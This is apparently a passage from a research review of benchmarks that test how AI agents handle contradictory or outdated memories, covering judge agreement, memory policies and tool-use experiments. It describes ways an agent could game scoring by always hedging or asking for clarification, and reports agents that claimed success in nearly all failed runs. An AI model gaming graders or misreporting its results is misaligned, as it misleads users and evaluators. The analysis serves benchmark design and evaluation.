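Five out of 70 is much lower than the 35.7 out of 100 that Mem0 announced for its own system. Differences in the version of Mem0, the answering model and the marking could contribute to the gap. Judges and question sets also vary between papers. *MemoryLACE* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o mini as its judge and tests only the 100,000-token conversations, which contain 40 contradiction questions.

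### When "never" comes first

Some of BEAM's contradictions may be ordinary updates. If a user says in March that she has never been to a webinar and mentions in May that she went to one last week, both statements were true when she made them, and the right answer to "Have I ever attended a webinar?" is yes. If she mentions the webinar first and says "never" later, the statements do conflict.

The prompt for choosing contradictions asks for pairs that "cannot both be true", but one of its examples pairs "Never attended X" with "Attended X event" without specifying which comes first. Human reviewers checked the questions and may have removed the bad ones. The published webinar example doesn't give dates, so a reader can't tell whether the agent should ask for clarification or answer yes.

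### How far the judges agree

For TANGLE, two people independently scored 556 responses. They gave the same score 59.1% of the time and were within one point of each other 85.8% of the time, but two people choosing at random from a five-level scale would be within one point 52% of the time. The weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.71, which still indicates fairly good agreement. They agreed least about source contradictions, where they were within one point 80.5% of the time.

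The two model judges' totals correlated at 0.84 across 2,705 responses, but the models could agree because they share a bias. Yang and colleagues report agreement among people and among models, but not how well the models' marks match people's. Tavakoli and colleagues report how well people agreed about the quality of BEAM's conversations, but not how well the judge's marks matched human ones.

Judges whose scores correlate strongly can also disagree about a single response. In one TANGLE item, Riley keeps restarting the same 30-minute piano routine and giving it up. GPT-4o answered once without distractors and once with six. Its second response was more personal, mentioning pop arrangements and printed fingering guides, but still didn't explain why the routine kept failing. As judges, GPT-5.4 gave the second response a higher total than the first (11 versus 8), while Opus gave it a lower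 one (7 versus 9).

### Hedging on everything

An agent could do well on BEAM's contradiction questions with very little memory. It could always reply, "You've given me contradictory information about this. Which is correct?" That reply meets the first and fourth requirements and would earn 50%, about ten times the best original score, if the judge accepted it as an attempt to answer. The judge might reject it, because its instructions require an answer to be on topic.

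Hedging is harder to catch when the reply includes the correct answer. Another BEAM question asks how much money the user has set aside for property, which has risen from $50,000 to $60,000. An agent could reply, "You've said both $50,000 and $60,000. Which is right?" The response has to state $60,000, and the judge is told not to penalise hedging if the content is there. That reply would probably get full marks, even though the agent hasn't worked out that the newer figure replaced the older one. An agent that always listed both values and asked which was right could pass both the update questions and the contradiction questions.

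TANGLE's rubric is stricter about vague hedges because it requires details of the particular conflict. Yang and colleagues tried two policies, always asking for more information and always keeping the alternatives open. They found that both avoid or delay committing to an answer without necessarily explaining the conflict, so the policies should lose marks for noticing and reasoning.

They also had models choose one of six actions before writing the response. The actions included committing to an answer, asking, and suggesting a trial that the user can reverse. This improved how Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o handled the conflicts but made little overall difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still chose to commit to an answer in 40% of the source contradictions.

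But none of TANGLE's items is meant to have evidence that settles the conflict. An agent could score close to 20 by always describing both sides in detail, giving conditional advice and asking a precise question. It would be tiresome to use, because it would do this even when the answer was clear.

Control items would show whether an agent asks for confirmation out of habit. Amina's item could have a second version with one more memory, a recent letter from the bank that confirms a business account. The agent should ask for confirmation in the first version and answer "business" in the second. If it asked on 90% of the unsettled items and 85% of the settled ones, its high score on the unsettled items would mostly reflect a habit of asking.

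## Tests in which the agent must act on a reversed fact

The benchmarks discussed so far grade an agent's written answers. An outdated belief can also cause an agent's actions to fail, such as when it books meetings or issues refunds. *TEPA*, which proposes a memory system of the same name, tests this with tools that work for a while and then stop working. After the change, an agent with an append-only memory completed 21.0% of its tasks, while an agent with no memory completed 30.9%.

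### A tool that stops working

The test is a stream of 160 tasks, repeated with 50 random seeds. For each task, the agent picks a tool, finds out whether it worked and updates its memory. A hidden rule determines which tool is right, and the tasks look much the same when the rule changes. The stream has four phases of 40 tasks: a stable one, one with light changes, a full reversal and a return. In a second version, which uses real files, the reversal changes the right tool for CSV files but not for JSON files.

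The table shows the percentage of reversal tasks that agents completed with some of the memory policies.

| Memory | What it does | Hidden rule | Real files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Retrieves nothing | 30.9 | 29.8 |
| Append-only | Keeps every entry in use | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Last-write-wins | Saves the latest tool that worked | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Reactive forgetting | Clears the memory after a failure | 79.6 | 77.1 |
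| Oracle reset | Clears the memory exactly when the rule changes | 81.2 | – |
| TEPA | Retires entries that new evidence contradicts | 95.0 | 95.0 |

The agents in these tests are simple deterministic programs, so the scores show how each policy affects an agent that trusts its memory, but not how a language model would behave.

### How a memory can do worse than none

Suppose an agent has learned that tool A reads CSV files, and the rule then changes to require tool B:

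1. The new task looks like the old ones, so the search returns the entry for tool A.
2. The agent uses tool A and fails. Without that entry, it would have fallen back on its default way of choosing, which sometimes picks tool B.
3. The entry for tool A stays in use, so the agent makes the same mistake on the next task.

An agent that always follows its memory succeeds only when the memory is still right, so the memory does harm whenever it is right less often than the agent would succeed without it. In the reversal phase, these rates were about 21% and 31%, respectively. The remaining successes with memory may have come mostly from tasks whose rule hadn't changed, like those with JSON files. In the earlier phases, the append-only memory did well, as it would on a recall test.

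Append-only memory does more harm when the agent can do well without memory. In a third test, in which user preferences change, the agent without memory succeeded in 83.7% of reversal tasks and the append-only agent in 13.8%. A version of TEPA that tests new entries before relying on them succeeded in 87.2%. Over all four phases, however, its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent without memory.

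### Why last-write-wins did not help

In this test, an agent using last-write-wins saves a tool to memory only after the tool has worked. Its memory lists tool A for CSV files, so it keeps using tool A and never succeeds with tool B. The newest entry for CSV files therefore still lists tool A.

TEPA also uses evidence against an entry. If *s* observations support the entry and *f* contradict it, TEPA estimates the chance that it still holds as (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). It archives the entry if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if fewer than 34% of recent outcomes support the entry, once there are at least three. The second test lets TEPA archive a reversed fact quickly. After 20 successes, the first test would require 49 failures, more than the reversal phase contains.

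Retiring entries was essential to TEPA's result, because its score fell to 21.1% without that step. But the comparison with last-write-wins is probably unfair. TEPA failed only about two of the 40 reversal tasks, while the oracle reset failed seven or eight even though it didn't have to discover the change, so TEPA must also have learned the new tool faster than the oracle reset did. TEPA reads a value from an evidence item after every task, including failed ones, so the evidence probably identifies the tool that would have worked. A last-write-wins memory that saved the same evidence could have switched after one failure. On FactConsolidation, where the history includes each new value, the two policies tied.

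TEPA's lead over the append-only memory also shrinks, from 74.0 points in the reversal phase to 16.7 over the full stream. The reversal phase alone should contribute 18.5 points to the overall lead, so TEPA must have done about 2.4 points worse than the append-only memory on the other 120 tasks. The likely reason is the return phase, when the old tool becomes right again and an agent that never dropped it has nothing to relearn.

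### The same failure in language models

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. Each model used a small calendar, task-list or mail service. In one case, a model scheduled an event and listed the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests" without notice. When asked to schedule another event, the model wrote "attendees" again, although the tool definition it was given listed "guests". The service accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, so it stored an event with no participants.

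The researchers compared agents that had learned on the current version, agents that had learned on the other version, and agents new to the task. The documentation was complete in some tests, but in others it left out what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or lowest.

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
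| Meaning of numbers left out | 63% | 100% | 23% |

In the control condition (middle column), agents with valid experience completed every task, so poor planning or tool use can't explain the failures in the last column.

When the documentation was incomplete, every agent with outdated experience first used the old meaning. The 23% that succeeded must have noticed and corrected the error.

The failure also appeared when the agents kept their experience in memory files, retrieved notes or saved scripts. In these tests, the final task depended on information from the earlier task, such as who was on "my review panel". The agents put the right people in their first request in at least 95% of runs, but often used the old field. Agents with out-of-date experience still did better than agents without the earlier task, which succeeded only 3–10% of the time. This fits the earlier calculation, since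 memory can hardly make results worse when agents without it nearly always fail.

### Failing to revise or failing to look

Many of these agents had not yet received any evidence against their belief. If an agent has learned that priority 4 is the highest, and neither the tool definition nor the documentation contradicts this, it can reasonably use 4 again. Its mistake is reporting success without checking the result.

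Agents that used the old form rarely read back what the service had stored. When they did, they revised the belief and corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. Agents without experience searched the documentation in 70% of runs when a number's meaning had changed and in every run when only the documentation listed the fields. Agents with experience searched it in at most 6% of runs in either case.

Some other failures look more like a refusal to revise. One model detected that the tool definition no longer included a field but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before. When Xu and colleagues added version numbers and a notice that the service had changed, success rose only from 46% to 50%. In another condition, the service returned the stored object after every request, and success rose from 45% to 79%. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object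 that showed the error and did not try again to fix it.

Telling the agent to check the stored result raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but more than doubled the number of model calls. Telling it to read the documentation worked almost perfectly when the instruction came with the request and the documentation contained the answer. When the answer was missing, success stayed at 25%.

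The experiment also raises a problem for benchmarks that supply a ready-made history, such as STALE and MemConflict. Agents succeeded in 46% of tasks after gaining out-of-date experience themselves, but in 88% after reading a history in which the researchers included a checking step. The agents copied the check along with the old request. A written history can therefore make an agent look better at revising beliefs than it would be in practice.

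### The right refund in memory

In these tests, the agent has to discover that the world has changed. In MERIT, the benchmark from *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026), a user tells the agent about the change. MERIT covers customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In a typical support case, a customer and the agent might agree on a $20 refund to be paid later. In the next session, they change it to $35. In the third, the customer asks for the refund without naming the amount, and the agent passes only if it pays $35.

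With GPT-4.1-mini, agents that could read the full history completed 95–100% of these updated-fact tasks, depending on the domain. Agents with a fact store that overwrote old values scored 75–100%, and those with an embedding search over past sessions scored 35–70%. Agents with both scored 50–80%, less than with the fact store alone in every domain, because the search also retrieved the old values.

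The search retrieved the current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. In the other 25, the agent failed with the right value in its prompt, and these cases would count as successes in a test of retrieval. The scores are consistent with a total of 60 tasks, which would mean that the search missed the value in only five of the 30 failures.

Mishra and Mishra describe this as agents ignoring their memories, but the search returned old and new values together with nothing to show which was newer, so the agents lacked the dates they needed to apply a supersession rule. The measure also doesn't distinguish a refund of the old amount from no refund at all. It slightly overstates the problem, because a person who checked 100 cases disagreed with the automatic marking in seven and found that the agent had used the value in all seven.

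### AgentMemoryBench

*Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* introduces AgentMemoryBench, whose five modes measure improvement, retention, forgetting, generalization and the resolution of knowledge conflicts over time. The settings include tool use through code, embodied tasks (acting in a physical or simulated environment), web interaction and long dialogues. The benchmark can also mix different kinds of task in one stream, so an agent has to track a user's preferences while it learns how to do its work.

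The benchmark measures both retention and conflict resolution, so it should also detect agents that discard too much. A test with only reversals would miss these agents.

### Actions or answers

One of MemoryAgentBench's reviewers asked why it had no action-heavy tasks, such as coding or tool use. Hu and colleagues gave three reasons for keeping to questions:

- Planning and execution errors would make it hard to isolate memory.
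- Their classification tasks already test the learning of rules and procedures.
- An agent that can't answer basic questions about its memory isn't ready for complex tasks.

*MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark of linked tasks over several sessions, describes retrieval, reasoning and action as "inherently coupled" and reports low success rates for current memory methods. When nearly every agent fails, it is hard to tell from the scores which memory method is better. Counting outdated actions can also mislead. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which changes what some commands do, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer outdated calls when difficulty increased because they gave up early.

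But good controls can remove much of this confusion. In MERIT, an agent without memory completed 83–100% of the tasks that didn't depend on an earlier session but none of those that did, so success on the latter required memory. Agents with the full history nearly always completed the updated-fact tasks, so execution errors can explain few of the search-based agent's failures. As another control, *StateWise* (2026) changes only one memory record. A wrong record led to unsafe actions and failed tasks. Removing it reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed.

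Questions don't fully isolate memory either, since FactConsolidation's multi-hop questions also test reasoning.

The second reason doesn't apply to reversals, because learning a classification rule from correct examples doesn't test whether an agent will drop a procedure that has stopped working.

The third reason is sensible only as a rule of thumb. An agent that has lost a refund amount can't pay it, but an agent can also answer a question correctly and then act wrongly, or the reverse. On STALE's propagated conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 handled more everyday requests correctly than direct questions about the same changes.

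Checking an agent's actions also reveals errors that the agent doesn't report. In Xu and colleagues' tests with complete documentation, agents with out-of-date experience reported success at the end of 347 of 348 failed runs, so a judge who read only the final message would have passed nearly all of them.

A benchmark can test both whether a model recognises that a belief is out of date and whether it acts on that knowledge. *When Memory Lies* (2026) gives a model written memories of an 8-by-8 grid with safe squares and holes, then changes some of the squares. The model judges which memories are out of date, then has to cross the grid. If it marks a memory as out of date but still follows it into a hole, it recognised the change without acting on it. A model that falls in after judging the same memory valid failed to recognise the change.
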